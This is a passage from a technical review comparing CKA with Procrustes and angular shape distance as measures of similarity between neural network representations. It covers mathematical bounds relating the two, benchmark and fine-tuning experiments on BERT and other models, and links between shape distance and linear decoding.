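The approximation assumes that the noise is nearly uncorrelated with the other directions, which is reasonable when there are many inputs. It closely matched the scores on five sets of recordings from the brains of nonhuman primates. For network A, it gives:

| Part of A replaced by noise | Cosine shape similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| One small direction | 0.995 | 0.9999 |
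| All hundred small directions | 0.50 | 0.990 |
| The large direction | 0.50 | 0.010 |

Cosine shape similarity falls equally in the last two rows because each replacement destroys half the variance, but CKA barely changes in one and drops sharply in the other. Converting cosines to angles makes small losses easier to see, because the arccosine is steepest near 1. With one small direction replaced, the angular shape distance is 5.7 degrees, while the corresponding angle for CKA is 0.8 degrees.

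A few directions can dominate CKA in large language models too. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neighbouring layers of Llama 2 chat models. The CKA between layers closely followed the CCA similarity between their top three principal components. The top component alone barely changed from layer to layer, and the pattern disappeared when the comparison used the top ten.

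### Two geometries on kernel matrices

Each score is also 1 minus half a squared distance between normalised kernel matrices. Harvey and colleagues write them as

CKA = 1 − ½ ‖K_X/‖K_X‖ − K_Y/‖K_Y‖‖²,

cos θ = 1 − ½ B(K_X/tr K_X, K_Y/tr K_Y)².

CKA compares kernel matrices by Euclidean distance, which treats each matrix as a plain list of numbers. Cosine shape similarity compares them by Bures distance, which equals the Procrustes distance between the activations. CKA also scales the matrices to Frobenius norm 1, while cosine shape similarity scales them to trace 1.

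The difference is easiest to see when two kernel matrices have the same eigenvectors. Euclidean distance then compares their eigenvalues, and Bures distance compares the square roots of their eigenvalues. Raising an eigenvalue from 0 to 1 or from 99 to 100 moves a matrix by a Euclidean distance of 1. The Bures distance is 1 in the first case and √100 − √99, or about 0.05, in the second. Adding a weak new direction is therefore a much larger change in Bures distance than strengthening a strong direction by the same amount.

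The geometries also differ when a straight path is extended. Suppose an eigenvalue is 4 in one kernel matrix and 1 in another. Another equal step along a Euclidean straight line gives −2, but no set of activations can have a kernel matrix with a negative eigenvalue. In Bures geometry, the same extension takes the eigenvalue's square root from 2 to 1 to 0, which is still valid. Harvey and colleagues note that such extrapolations occur when researchers train networks to increase CKA. They recommend judging case by case whether the Euclidean version is good enough.

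### How far apart the scores can be

Two inequalities between matrix norms limit the disagreement. For any matrix A of rank r,

‖A‖ ≤ ‖A‖∗ ≤ √r ‖A‖.

The left inequality holds because the square of a sum of nonnegative numbers is at least the sum of their squares. The right inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz applied to r singular values.

Let r_X and r_Y be the ranks of the two kernel matrices. The trace of a kernel matrix is its nuclear norm, so

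cos²θ = ‖XᵀY‖∗² / (‖K_X‖∗ ‖K_Y‖∗).

The rank of the cross-covariance is at most the smaller of r_X and r_Y. Making the numerator as large as the inequalities allow and the denominator as small gives an upper bound, and doing the reverse gives a lower bound:

CKA / √(r_X r_Y) ≤ cos²θ ≤ min(r_X, r_Y) · CKA.

If both ranks are 1, the bounds meet and CKA equals cos²θ. For example, the cosine shape similarity between two single neurons is the absolute value of their correlation, and their CKA is the square of that correlation. In this case, a cosine shape similarity of 0.5 and a CKA of 0.25 describe the same relationship, so the raw values of the two scores shouldn't be compared directly.

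The bounds become too loose to be useful at higher ranks. Networks A and B both have rank 101, so their CKA of 0.990 implies only that their cosine shape similarity is between 0.10 and 1. Any useful bound must depend on the ranks. Suppose two networks share one direction with singular value g, and each also has g³ directions with singular value 1 that are orthogonal to all of the other's directions. Their cosine shape similarity is 1/(g + 1) and their CKA is g/(g + 1). With g = 10 these are 0.09 and 0.91, and as g grows they approach 0 and 1.

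Harvey and colleagues also compared the scores on random matrices. They drew the square roots of 10-by-10 kernel matrices from Wishart distributions, which produce random positive semidefinite matrices of a chosen rank. In one set of pairs, they drew a rank-1 and a rank-5 matrix independently. In the other, they made the second matrix by adding a random rank-4 matrix to the rank-1 matrix, so the two were related. Pairs with the same CKA could have a range of cosine shape similarities, and the scores could differ by a factor of two or three.

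These simulations show that the scores are not interchangeable, but not how often they disagree on trained networks. The low ranks used in the simulations also limited how much the scores could disagree. With ranks 1 and 5, the bounds keep cos²θ between 0.45 times CKA and CKA itself, a much narrower range than for two layers with hundreds of active directions.

### A tighter relation through square roots

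The ranks drop out if CKA is computed from the square roots of the kernel matrices instead of the matrices themselves. Call this score κ:

κ = tr(K_X^½ K_Y^½) / √(tr K_X · tr K_Y).

The square roots K_X^½ and K_Y^½ are possible activation matrices, each with M neurons, whose kernel matrices are K_X and K_Y. Cosine shape similarity, cos θ, is the largest normalised overlap between these two matrices under any rotation, and κ is their normalised overlap without rotation. So κ cannot exceed cos θ.

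A bound in the other direction comes from quantum information theory. Scale both kernel matrices to trace 1 and call them R and S. Then

2 − 2κ = ‖R^½ − S^½‖² ≤ ‖R − S‖∗ ≤ 2√(1 − cos²θ).

The first inequality is a standard result on square roots of positive semidefinite matrices. The second is one of the Fuchs–van de Graaf inequalities, which use fidelity to bound the difference between two quantum states. Together with κ ≤ cos θ, this gives

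1 − cos θ ≤ 1 − κ ≤ sin θ.

If cosine shape similarity is 0.99, for instance, κ must be between 0.86 and 0.99, whatever the ranks.

When the two kernel matrices have the same eigenvectors, as they do for any pair among networks A to D, κ equals cos θ exactly. For these networks, cosine shape similarity is CKA computed after replacing every eigenvalue of the kernel matrices with its square root, which reduces the ratio of the large eigenvalue to each small one from 100 to 10.

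### When high CKA forces a small Procrustes distance

For a fixed number of inputs, a sequence of kernel matrices that approaches a limit in one geometry also approaches it in the other. Disagreement between the two scores must therefore vanish as either approaches 1. In practice, we need to know how close to 1 CKA must be for the disagreement to be small.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give an answer as part of a study of when networks that solve the same hard task must develop matching representations. Write c for CKA. Multiply X by a factor τ chosen so that the two kernel matrices have the same Frobenius norm, and let r be the rank of K_Y − τ²K_X, which is at most the total number of neurons in the two networks. Their lemma states that

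d(Y, τX)² ≤ √(2r) · ‖K_Y‖ · √(1 − c).

The proof has three steps:

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| d(Y, τX)² ≤ ‖K_Y − τ²K_X‖∗ | The inequality for square roots used above, also called the Powers–Størmer inequality |
| ‖K_Y − τ²K_X‖∗ ≤ √r ‖K_Y − τ²K_X‖ | The nuclear norm is at most √r times the Frobenius norm |
| ‖K_Y − τ²K_X‖² = 2‖K_Y‖²(1 − c) | Expanding the square, with both matrices at the same norm |

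If c = 1, the right side is zero and the representations match perfectly after rotation and scaling. Below 1, the rank matters a great deal. For networks A and B, τ = 1, r = 200 and 1 − c is about 0.0099. The bound is

√400 × 100.5 × √0.0099 = 200,

which is exactly their squared Procrustes distance. The pair in the reversal is therefore as far apart as the lemma permits. To guarantee that a network lies within 10 degrees of A when r = 200, the lemma requires a CKA of about 0.99999. If the kernel matrices differ in only two directions, 0.9991 is enough.

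The bound on the distance itself shrinks with the fourth root of 1 − c, so halving the bound requires making 1 − c 16 times smaller. Yamins and Nayebi show that making it 4 times smaller is enough for networks of fixed rank whose nonzero eigenvalues stay well away from zero, because the matrix square root changes smoothly under those conditions.

The rank factor also explains a result from Cloos and colleagues that seems to contradict the lemma. They used gradient-based optimisation to find which pairs of scores a synthetic dataset could have when compared with a recording from the frontal eye field, a brain region that helps control eye movements. A dataset with a high score based on angular shape distance had to have high CKA too, but a dataset with high CKA didn't need a high shape score. The recording had 278 principal components, so r could be in the hundreds, and a CKA that is usually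 considered high may still be too low for the lemma to guarantee much.

High cosine shape similarity also does not guarantee high CKA for every dataset. Networks C and D are identical except that C has a large direction that D lacks. Their cosine shape similarity is 0.894, but their CKA is 0.371. If they shared 10,000 small directions and C's large direction had a singular value of 16, the scores would be 0.987 and 0.364. Cloos and colleagues limit their claim to the recording they tested.

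### Whether strong directions should dominate

Kornblith and colleagues defend CKA's emphasis on strong directions by arguing that distances between a network's responses depend mainly on its large principal components and are useful in practice. Style transfer, for example, redraws a photograph in the style of a painting by matching a network's responses to the images. Noise in weak directions is another reason to prefer CKA, just as it was a reason to prefer Procrustes distance to CCA. If the hundred small directions in A and B are independent measurement noise, a CKA of 0.990 better describes how similar A and B are than a cosine shape similarity of 0.50.

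Kornblith and colleagues directed their argument at CCA, not at Procrustes distance. A direction with ten times the singular value of another counts 100 times as much in the variance and 10,000 times as much in the squared norm of a kernel matrix. Their argument does not show that a similarity measure should use the second weighting rather than the first.

The argument for Procrustes distance is that weak directions can contain information a task needs. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between copies of BERT trained from different random starts. CKA detected the change after 97% of the components were deleted, when a simple sentiment classifier trained on the layer had fallen from 80% to 63% accuracy. Procrustes distance detected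 it after about 85% were deleted, when accuracy was 70%. Each measure has its own threshold, so late detection can also mean that a measure finds large differences between random starts. Cloos and colleagues avoided this complication by optimising synthetic data directly. In the frontal eye field data, even a CKA near 1 did not ensure that a decoder could tell whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion as well from the synthetic data as from the real recording.

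As with the rescaled ReLU neuron described earlier, the strength of a direction can also change while the network's function stays the same. Yamins and Nayebi consider two networks that compute the same function from the same two features. One has M copies of the first feature and one of the second, and the other has the reverse. The output weights are divided among the copies, so the duplication has no effect on the output. If the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, then

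CKA = 2M/(M² + 1) and cos θ = 2√M/(M + 1).

With M = 10, CKA is 0.20 and cosine shape similarity is 0.57, but both approach zero as M grows. Procrustes distance therefore reduces this problem but doesn't solve it.

CKA and Procrustes distance fail in different ways, so a disagreement between them can help locate a difference between networks. High CKA with low cosine shape similarity, as for A and B, suggests that the networks share a few strong directions but that many weak ones don't match. The opposite pattern, as for C and D, suggests that many weak directions match but a strong one differs. The singular values of each network and of their cross-covariance can confirm either explanation.

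## How do Procrustes distance and CKA compare in experiments?

The constructed networks A to D show that Procrustes distance and CKA can rank the same networks differently. Comparing the two measures on trained networks raises three questions. Do they agree on broad contrasts, such as trained against untrained networks? Do they agree on how to rank similar networks? When they disagree, which one better tracks an outside criterion, such as accuracy?

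The claim that Procrustes distance works better concerns outside criteria, and it goes back to Ding and colleagues.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues judged similarity measures roughly as doctors judge a diagnostic test. A measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific enough to ignore changes that don't. Their collection contained four sets of networks:

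- 10 copies of BERT base (12 layers of 768 neurons), pretrained from different random starts
- 100 copies of BERT base, all fine-tuned from one pretrained network
- 100 smaller BERT networks, covering every combination of 10 pretraining starts and 10 fine-tuning starts
- 100 ResNet-14 image classifiers, trained from different random starts

The specificity test used five pairs of BERT base networks that differed only in their random initialization. Layer 7 of one network should be closer to layer 7 of the other network in its pair than to distant layers of its own network. CKA did best, placing the other network's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same network. Procrustes distance did this only for layers four or five steps away. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) averages the canonical correlations, with more weight on directions that account for more of the representation. It failed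 the test, placing the other network's layer 7 farther away than every other layer of the same network.

The sensitivity test, which deleted principal components as described in the previous section, reversed the order. PWCCA detected a change first, after about 55% of the components were deleted, followed by Procrustes distance and then CKA.

Based on the formulas, Procrustes distance should rank in the middle on both tests, because it gives weak directions more weight than CKA does and less than CCA does. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization mainly adds noise to weak directions, so a measure passes the specificity test by giving those directions little weight. The sensitivity test deletes the weakest directions first, so a measure does better on it by giving them a lot of weight.

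### Rank correlations with accuracy

In a more quantitative test, Ding and colleagues took the most accurate representation in a set as the reference. For every other representation, they calculated the difference in accuracy from the reference and the distance from it under each similarity measure, then computed the Spearman rank correlation between the two. Depending on the test, accuracy was either that of a probe, a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations, or that of the whole network on inputs unlike its training data. The table gives the correlations, where higher is better.

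| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and random start | Question-answering probe | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT layer and random start | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and random start | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning start | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning starts | Antonym test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
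| Pretraining and fine-tuning starts | Number test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| ResNet layer and random start | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| ResNet layer and random start | House-number probe | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| ResNet random start | Corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

(The paper's main results table swaps two numbers in the last row, so the values here come from its appendix. PWCCA has no image results because there were fewer inputs than dimensions.)

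CKA leads in five of the nine rows, and Procrustes distance and PWCCA lead in two each. The argument for Procrustes distance is its consistency. It is never last in the language tests, and it has the highest average there, at 0.580 compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. On images, CKA has a slightly higher average than Procrustes distance (0.312 compared with 0.303), but Procrustes distance scores higher on both image probes under Kendall's tau, another rank correlation.

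The most informative comparison uses HANS, a dataset containing sentence pairs that mislead models relying on shared words. The 100 networks had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy was similar on ordinary sentences but ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on the part of HANS used here. Ding and colleagues computed the distances only on ordinary sentences, so differences in how the networks represented those sentences predicted differences in their behaviour on HANS.

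They also resampled the 100 networks 2,000 times to check whether the differences between measures could be due to chance. In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA reliably beat Procrustes distance, which reliably beat CKA. In the last layer, the correlations were 0.574 for PWCCA, 0.465 for Procrustes distance and 0.192 for CKA. Results in the earlier layers were mixed, with CKA about 0.01 ahead of Procrustes distance in layers 6 and 7.

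The HANS result also undermines the specificity test, which treats differences between random starts as noise. On HANS, the random start changed behaviour a lot, and PWCCA, which had failed the specificity test, tracked the change better than Procrustes distance or CKA. The plain average of the canonical correlations did slightly better than PWCCA, at 0.58 across the twelve layers.

Ding and colleagues explain their results by these different weights, which they derive for representations with the same singular vectors. The explanation accounts well for the deletion test, which changes only the smallest singular values. It is only a possible explanation for HANS, because fine-tuning can also change the singular vectors.

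### A larger benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, tested 24 similarity measures on 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Their benchmark has six tests:

- **Accuracy difference** and **output difference** use ten networks that differ only in training seed. The score is the rank correlation between a measure and the difference in the networks' accuracy or predictions.
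- **Random labels**, **shortcuts** and **augmentation** use groups of five networks. The groups differ in how many training labels were wrong, how often a planted clue gave away the answer (a coloured dot, in the case of images), or how heavily the training data were altered. A score of 1 means that every pair from the same group is more similar than every pair from different groups. With three groups, chance gives about 0.29.
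- **Layer order** checks whether layers farther apart in a network are less similar.

The angular shape distance and Procrustes distance on matrices of norm 1 get identical scores wherever both appear, because the tests use only the order of the distances and one distance always rises with the other. Ordinary Procrustes distance, which keeps differences in size, often gets a different score.

Across all tests, CKA ranked first of the 24 measures on text, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Normalised Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half but did not rank first in any domain. The best measure on images was Jaccard similarity, which measures how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks.

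The next table averages the published graph results over ten combinations of architecture and dataset, except for augmentation, which uses nine. Output difference here means the divergence between the networks' predicted probabilities.

| Test on graphs | Angular shape distance | Procrustes, size kept | CKA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Output difference | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
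| Random labels | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Shortcuts | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Augmentation | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Layer order | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

On average, the angular shape distance scores higher than CKA on output difference and layer order, and lower on random labels and augmentation. For a single dataset and architecture, the gap can be large in either direction. On OGBN-Arxiv, a network of citations between computer science papers, CKA separated the random-label groups perfectly for all three architectures, while the angular distance scored between 0.73 and 0.83. But for GraphSAGE, one of those architectures, CKA scored only 0.46 on layer order, compared with 0.99 for the angular distance.

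Keeping the overall size of the responses raised the Procrustes score on OGBN-Arxiv to at least 0.92 for random labels and to 1.00 for augmentation, so size must carry information about how these networks were trained. But it carries little information about their predictions, since keeping it cut the average score for output difference from 0.26 to 0.03.

For text and images, Klabunde and colleagues give one worked case each: BERT on film-review sentiment, and ResNet-18 on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

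| Test | BERT: angular | BERT: size kept | BERT: CKA | ResNet: angular | ResNet: size kept | ResNet: CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.14 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Output difference | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Random labels | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
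| Layer order | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

For the ResNet, CKA equals or beats both versions of Procrustes distance on every test. The BERT results are mixed. BERT's augmentation scores are weaker than they look because that test had only two groups, which raises the chance level to about 0.44.

Results for three language models on two datasets also mostly favour CKA. It correlated better than the angular distance with accuracy differences in five of the six combinations, and with differences in predicted probabilities in four. CKA's largest lead on accuracy was for ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on film reviews (a correlation of 0.66 against 0.34). The angular distance had its largest lead on predicted probabilities for SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on sentence pairs (0.39 against 0.08). Ten networks give only 45 pairs, and each network appears in nine of them,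 so one unusual network can change these correlations a lot.

ReSi therefore doesn't support a general preference for Procrustes distance. It also doesn't directly contradict the earlier study, because that study compared many layers by probe accuracy, while ReSi uses only the last hidden layer except in its layer-order test.

### Broad contrasts and close rankings

Khaous and Wisniewski compared representations of speech with the positions of vowels on a plane whose axes are the two lowest formants, or resonances of the vocal tract. Standard signal processing measures these formants from a recording without using any of the models under test.

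They took recordings in 15 languages and averaged each representation's responses to every vowel category. They then scored how well the resulting arrangement matched the formant plane, using RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance. The 27 representations consisted of:

- eight pretrained speech and audio models
- four neural audio codecs, which learn to compress sound
- four sets of features that involve no learning, such as spectral measurements
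- nine untrained networks with random weights
- one image model, run at two frame rates

The table shows how well the measures agreed in ranking these representations. A correlation of 1 means the rankings had the same order, and the brackets give the reported intervals.

| Measures | All 27 | 16, without untrained networks and image model | The same 16, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.969 [0.913, 0.985] | 0.868 [0.617, 0.959] | 0.856 |
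| RSA and Procrustes | 0.967 [0.894, 0.988] | 0.909 [0.638, 0.976] | 0.635 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.944 [0.893, 0.974] | 0.779 [0.609, 0.918] | 0.785 |

Much of the agreement in the first column comes from the easy contrast between trained models and controls. Including untrained networks in a study can therefore make measures appear to agree even if they disagree about the models of interest. Among the 16 models, CKA changed the order most, moving one codec and a model pretrained on music up and a model trained on transcripts down.

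By all three measures, pretrained models matched the vowel plane better than spectral features did. The raw gap was four times larger for RSA (0.0467) than for Procrustes (0.0117), with CKA in between (0.0289). These gaps are not directly comparable, because untrained networks already scored 0.826 on the Procrustes scale, against 0.502 for RSA. As a share of the distance from the untrained networks' score to a perfect match, the gaps were 9.4% for RSA, 8.7% for CKA and 6.7% for Procrustes, with overlapping intervals.

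Where the rankings are close, these figures do not show which measure gives the correct order. The formant plane gives the correct arrangement of the vowels, but the correct order of the 16 representations is not independently known. The Procrustes results also depend on Khaous and Wisniewski's optional first step of reducing the representations to two dimensions, which can discard real differences in shape.

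As the opening section described, changing which vowel categories were compared shifted the gap between pretrained models and spectral features by more than the size of the gap. The number of categories hardly affected the gap's average size, which changed by 0.005 between five categories and 28. The choice of categories affects rankings more when the set is small. For the 16 representations in English, two random selections of 14 vowel categories gave rankings that correlated at 0.838, higher than the 0.635 between RSA and Procrustes. With five categories, the correlation fell to 0.313. Spanish, Mandarin and Polish have about five vowel categories, so for these languages the choice of vowels may matter more than the choice of measure.

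### Changes during fine-tuning

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, used both measures to find where language models change when fine-tuned on a new objective. The main experiments covered 226 training runs on nine models, including transformers, a state-space model and a recurrent network. Billa recorded responses to 290 inputs at seven depths, before and after each run, and measured the change at each depth with Procrustes distance on normalised matrices and with 1 minus CKA. Billa then fitted a straight line to each measure's values across depth. A positive slope means that layers near the output changed more.

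The slopes from Procrustes distance and CKA had the same sign in all 226 runs. Most of this agreement was easy to achieve, because under standard training 189 of 190 slopes were positive by either measure. A harder test is a set of 20 runs in which Billa rescaled every layer's update to the same fraction of its weights, because later layers usually receive larger updates. In seven of these runs, the Procrustes and CKA slopes were both negative, although two of the seven Procrustes slopes were almost exactly zero.

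Agreement on the sign is agreement only on a broad contrast, so it gives little information about how much each layer changed. By CKA, the last layer accounted for 100% of the measured change in OPT and 98% in GPT-2. Strong directions dominate CKA, so it could have missed changes in weak directions of earlier layers.

Procrustes distance and CKA gave different results when Billa applied them to gradients instead of activations. Billa wanted to predict how much a new training objective would reshape a model by comparing the gradients that two objectives produce at its last layer. CKA was 0.0 for every pair of objectives. Procrustes distances were close to their maximum of √2 (about 1.414) but still varied, ranging from 1.127 to 1.405 between a model's original objective and the others.

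If both measures used the same matrices, the CKA values can't have been exactly zero, because that would require a cross-covariance of zero, which would make every Procrustes distance √2. The zeros are more likely very small numbers that were rounded. Procrustes distances below √2 don't prove that the gradients are related, since chance overlap in a finite sample also lowers them.

The Procrustes distances had some predictive value. In eight of the nine models, objectives with more distant gradients tended to produce steeper slopes. A simpler measure, the cosine between average gradients, was related to slope in the expected direction in all nine.

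Procrustes distance can mislead when used to compare the gradients of different training objectives. BERT's original objective is to predict hidden words, and a close variant hides whole spans of words. The Procrustes distance between the gradients of these two objectives was 1.318, almost as large as the 1.353 between the original and SimCSE, a very different objective based on comparing sentences. Yet the variant's average slope was 0.221, close to the original's 0.259 and far from SimCSE's 0.533. The cosine distance between the variant and the original was only 0.028.

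### Procrustes distance as a training target

*Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) compares the measures by using them in distillation, which trains a small student network to imitate a large teacher. The training loss had up to three parts: errors in predicting the correct labels, differences from the teacher's outputs, and the distance between the two networks' hidden representations.

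The teacher was a fine-tuned BERT-large with 24 layers, and the student was BERT-base with half its layers removed. In the simplest version, only the middle layers of the two networks had to match. In CoLA the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, in RTE whether one sentence follows from another, and in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table gives a correlation score for CoLA and accuracy for the others, all out of 100.

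| Training loss | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 51.02 | 61.73 | 81.6 |
| Labels and teacher outputs | 51.52 | 63.89 | 81.3 |
| CKA only | 10.66 | 47.29 | 68.3 |
| Procrustes only | 11.94 | 56.31 | 68.3 |
| CKA and teacher outputs | 52.03 | 64.62 | 81.1 |
| Procrustes and teacher outputs | 51.03 | 63.37 | 79.1 |
| CKA, teacher outputs and labels | 52.04 | 64.62 | 81.3 |
| Procrustes, teacher outputs and labels | 54.97 | 65.70 | 83.5 |

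Procrustes distance produced the best student on every task when the loss included all three parts. When the labels were left out, CKA produced the best student on every task. Matching representations alone produced poor students with either measure, because that loss contains no information about which answer the student should give.

Some margins are very small. For example, the best RTE scores correspond to 182 and 179 correct answers out of 277. The significance tests compared each student with one trained only on labels, so they do not show that Procrustes distance beats CKA.

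The paper also reports distilling OPT, a language model, from 13 billion to 1.3 billion parameters and testing the students on three sets of instructions. Students trained with Procrustes distance scored 11.11, 17.59 and 8.33 on Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with reference answers, and those trained with CKA scored 11.00, 17.57 and 8.30. A third loss, the Euclidean distance between the kernel matrices, gave 11.07, 17.60 and 8.31. That loss uses the same geometry as CKA but doesn't rescale the matrices, so the small advantage over CKA may not be specific to Procrustes distance.

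A synthetic experiment gives clearer evidence that a student learns different representations depending on which measure it is trained to optimise. The teacher's representation consisted of 22,026 nearly perpendicular vectors in 1,000 dimensions, and the student had 500 dimensions. Minimising Procrustes distance preserved more of this arrangement than minimising 1 minus CKA, even after CKA had become almost perfect.

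CKA might do worse as a training target and still rank trained networks well, because a loss must also produce useful gradients and have the right weight relative to the other parts of the objective.

### What would count as a fair test

The choice of criterion can determine which measure does better. Deleting the smallest components favours measures that give weak directions more weight, while treating variation between random starts as noise favours measures that give those directions less. A fair comparison would use differences in behaviour that arise through ordinary training, and several of them, because the ReSi rankings change from test to test.

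Procrustes distance and CKA should be given the same centred matrices, scaled the same way, with dimensionality reduction applied to both or neither. They also need enough inputs that sampling bias isn't mistaken for a difference between networks. A test of close rankings should score the measures on similar trained networks and report untrained controls separately. Repeating the comparison on other inputs would show whether one measure's advantage depends on the particular set of images or sentences.

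Uncertainty in the difference between Procrustes and CKA scores should be calculated by resampling whole networks, because resampling pairs of networks treats two comparisons that share a network as independent. For distillation, a fair test would tune the weight of each loss separately and compare the resulting student networks directly over many random starts.

The HANS experiment comes closest to this standard. It compared the measures against behaviour that was defined independently of both, its 100 networks differed only in how fine-tuning was initialised, and the resampling tested the difference between measures directly. Procrustes distance did better than CKA in the later layers, and PWCCA did better than both. But all 100 networks came from a single pretrained BERT, and the experiment considered only one kind of error on one kind of sentence.

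## What does a shape distance say about the information a network carries?

In the HANS experiment, distances measured on ordinary sentences predicted how networks would behave on misleading ones. Procrustes distance uses only the positions of points, so it isn't obvious why it should predict behaviour. Linear readouts, which are weighted sums of a layer's neurons, are one way to connect these positions to behaviour. If a readout recovers a property of the input, the next layer or brain region can easily use that property. Harvey and colleagues worked out what CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance imply about such readouts in their 2024 paper on decodable information.

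### Comparing readouts

A task here is a list z of M target numbers, one per input. For example, the target might be 1 for each picture of a dog and −1 for every other picture. A readout from X is a weighted sum of its neurons, Xw, with the weights w chosen to maximise

(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second is a penalty. With C = XᵀX/M as the covariance matrix, the penalty matrix is G = μC + λI, so

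wᵀGw = (μ/M)‖Xw‖² + λ‖w‖².

Here μ sets the cost of a strong output and λ the cost of strong weights. (The paper calls them a and b.) Setting μ = 1 gives ridge regression. The best weights are w = G⁻¹Xᵀz/M, which make the readout

Xw = L_X z, where L_X = XG⁻¹Xᵀ/M.

The matrix L_X turns any target into the network's best attempt at it. The second network has its own weights v and its own matrix L_Y. On a single task, the two readouts have the inner product zᵀL_X L_Y z. To average over tasks, suppose that each input's target has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the targets of all other inputs. The average inner product is then tr(L_X L_Y), and the average squared difference between the readouts is

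D² = ‖L_X − L_Y‖².

Call D the decoding distance. Dividing the average inner product by ‖L_X‖‖L_Y‖ gives a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Different penalties recover existing measures:

| μ | λ | What the readout does | Measure recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any positive value | Reproduces each response pattern in proportion to its variance | The score is CKA |
| 1 | 0 | Reproduces every available pattern in full | For full-rank networks of equal width, the score is the mean squared canonical correlation |
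| 1 | Positive | Reproduces strong patterns almost in full and shrinks weak ones | D is the GULP distance |

Networks A and B from the comparison with CKA share one strong pattern but none of their hundred weak ones. If the penalty applies only to the readout's weights, the readout reproduces the strong pattern 100 times as fully as a weak one. The two networks' readouts are then nearly the same on a typical task, and the score is 0.990. If the penalty applies only to the readout's output, all 101 patterns count equally and the score is 1/101, or about 0.01.

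These averages also depend on the assumption that targets are uncorrelated, which amounts to giving even similar pictures their own random labels. Real tasks usually give similar pictures similar labels, so Harvey and colleagues insert a matrix K_z of covariances between targets, which changes the average inner product to tr(L_X K_z L_Y). If every task depended only on A's weak patterns, this average would be zero for A and B under any of the penalties in the table.

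### Bounds on Procrustes distance

None of these penalties gives Procrustes distance, but Harvey and colleagues proved that Procrustes distance and the decoding distance limit each other. Their theorem applies to the normalised matrices X̃ = XG^(−½)/√M and Ỹ, defined in the same way, whose kernel matrices are L_X and L_Y. Let d be the Procrustes distance between X̃ and Ỹ, and let t = tr L_X + tr L_Y. Then

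d⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (2td² − d⁴)/R.

Solving for d² instead gives

t − √(t² − RD²) ≤ d² ≤ √R · D.

R is the participation ratio of L_X − L_Y, defined as its squared nuclear norm divided by its squared Frobenius norm. It measures roughly how many directions the difference between the readouts occupies. R is n if the difference has n equal singular values, and close to 1 if one singular value dominates.

The bounds are easier to read when both traces equal 1. One way to arrange this is to set μ = 0 and make λ each network's total variance. X̃ is then X/‖X‖, and d² = 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angular shape distance. Substituting this gives

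2(1 − cos θ)/√R ≤ D ≤ 2 sin θ/√R.

D equals the nuclear norm of L_X − L_Y divided by √R, by the definition of R. The bounds then follow from the inequalities for that norm in the comparison with CKA.

When L_X and L_Y have equal traces, the eigenvalues of L_X − L_Y sum to zero, so R is at least 2 and D never exceeds √2 sin θ, whatever the number of neurons. The guarantee in the other direction weakens as R grows, because a difference spread over many directions can have a large nuclear norm but a small Frobenius norm.

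The constructed networks A to D show how tight the bounds can be:

| Compared with A | θ | R | Lower bound on D | D | Upper bound on D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60.0° | 200 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.122 |
| C | 18.4° | 4.0 | 0.052 | 0.302 | 0.318 |
| D | 45.0° | 4.0 | 0.294 | 0.502 | 0.711 |

B's decoding distance from A equals its lower bound, and C's is close to its upper bound, so B is closer to A than C is, as it was under CKA. The bounds alone would allow C's distance to vary by a factor of six.

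### From distance to function, and back

The theorem guarantees that a small shape distance means a small decoding distance, but only in absolute terms. With the traces set to 1, readouts from a high-dimensional network are also small. For example, two networks might share 10,000 weak directions with singular value 1, while one has an extra direction with singular value 16. Their shape distance is only 9.1 degrees, and their decoding distance D is 0.025. But a typical readout from the network without the extra direction has a size of 0.010, so the decoding distance is two and a half times as large.

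A small distance between two networks also doesn't guarantee that they support a particular task equally well. Replacing one of A's hundred weak patterns with noise produces a network only 5.7 degrees from A. But a target that follows that pattern, which a readout with unrestricted weights could decode perfectly from A, becomes almost undecodable.

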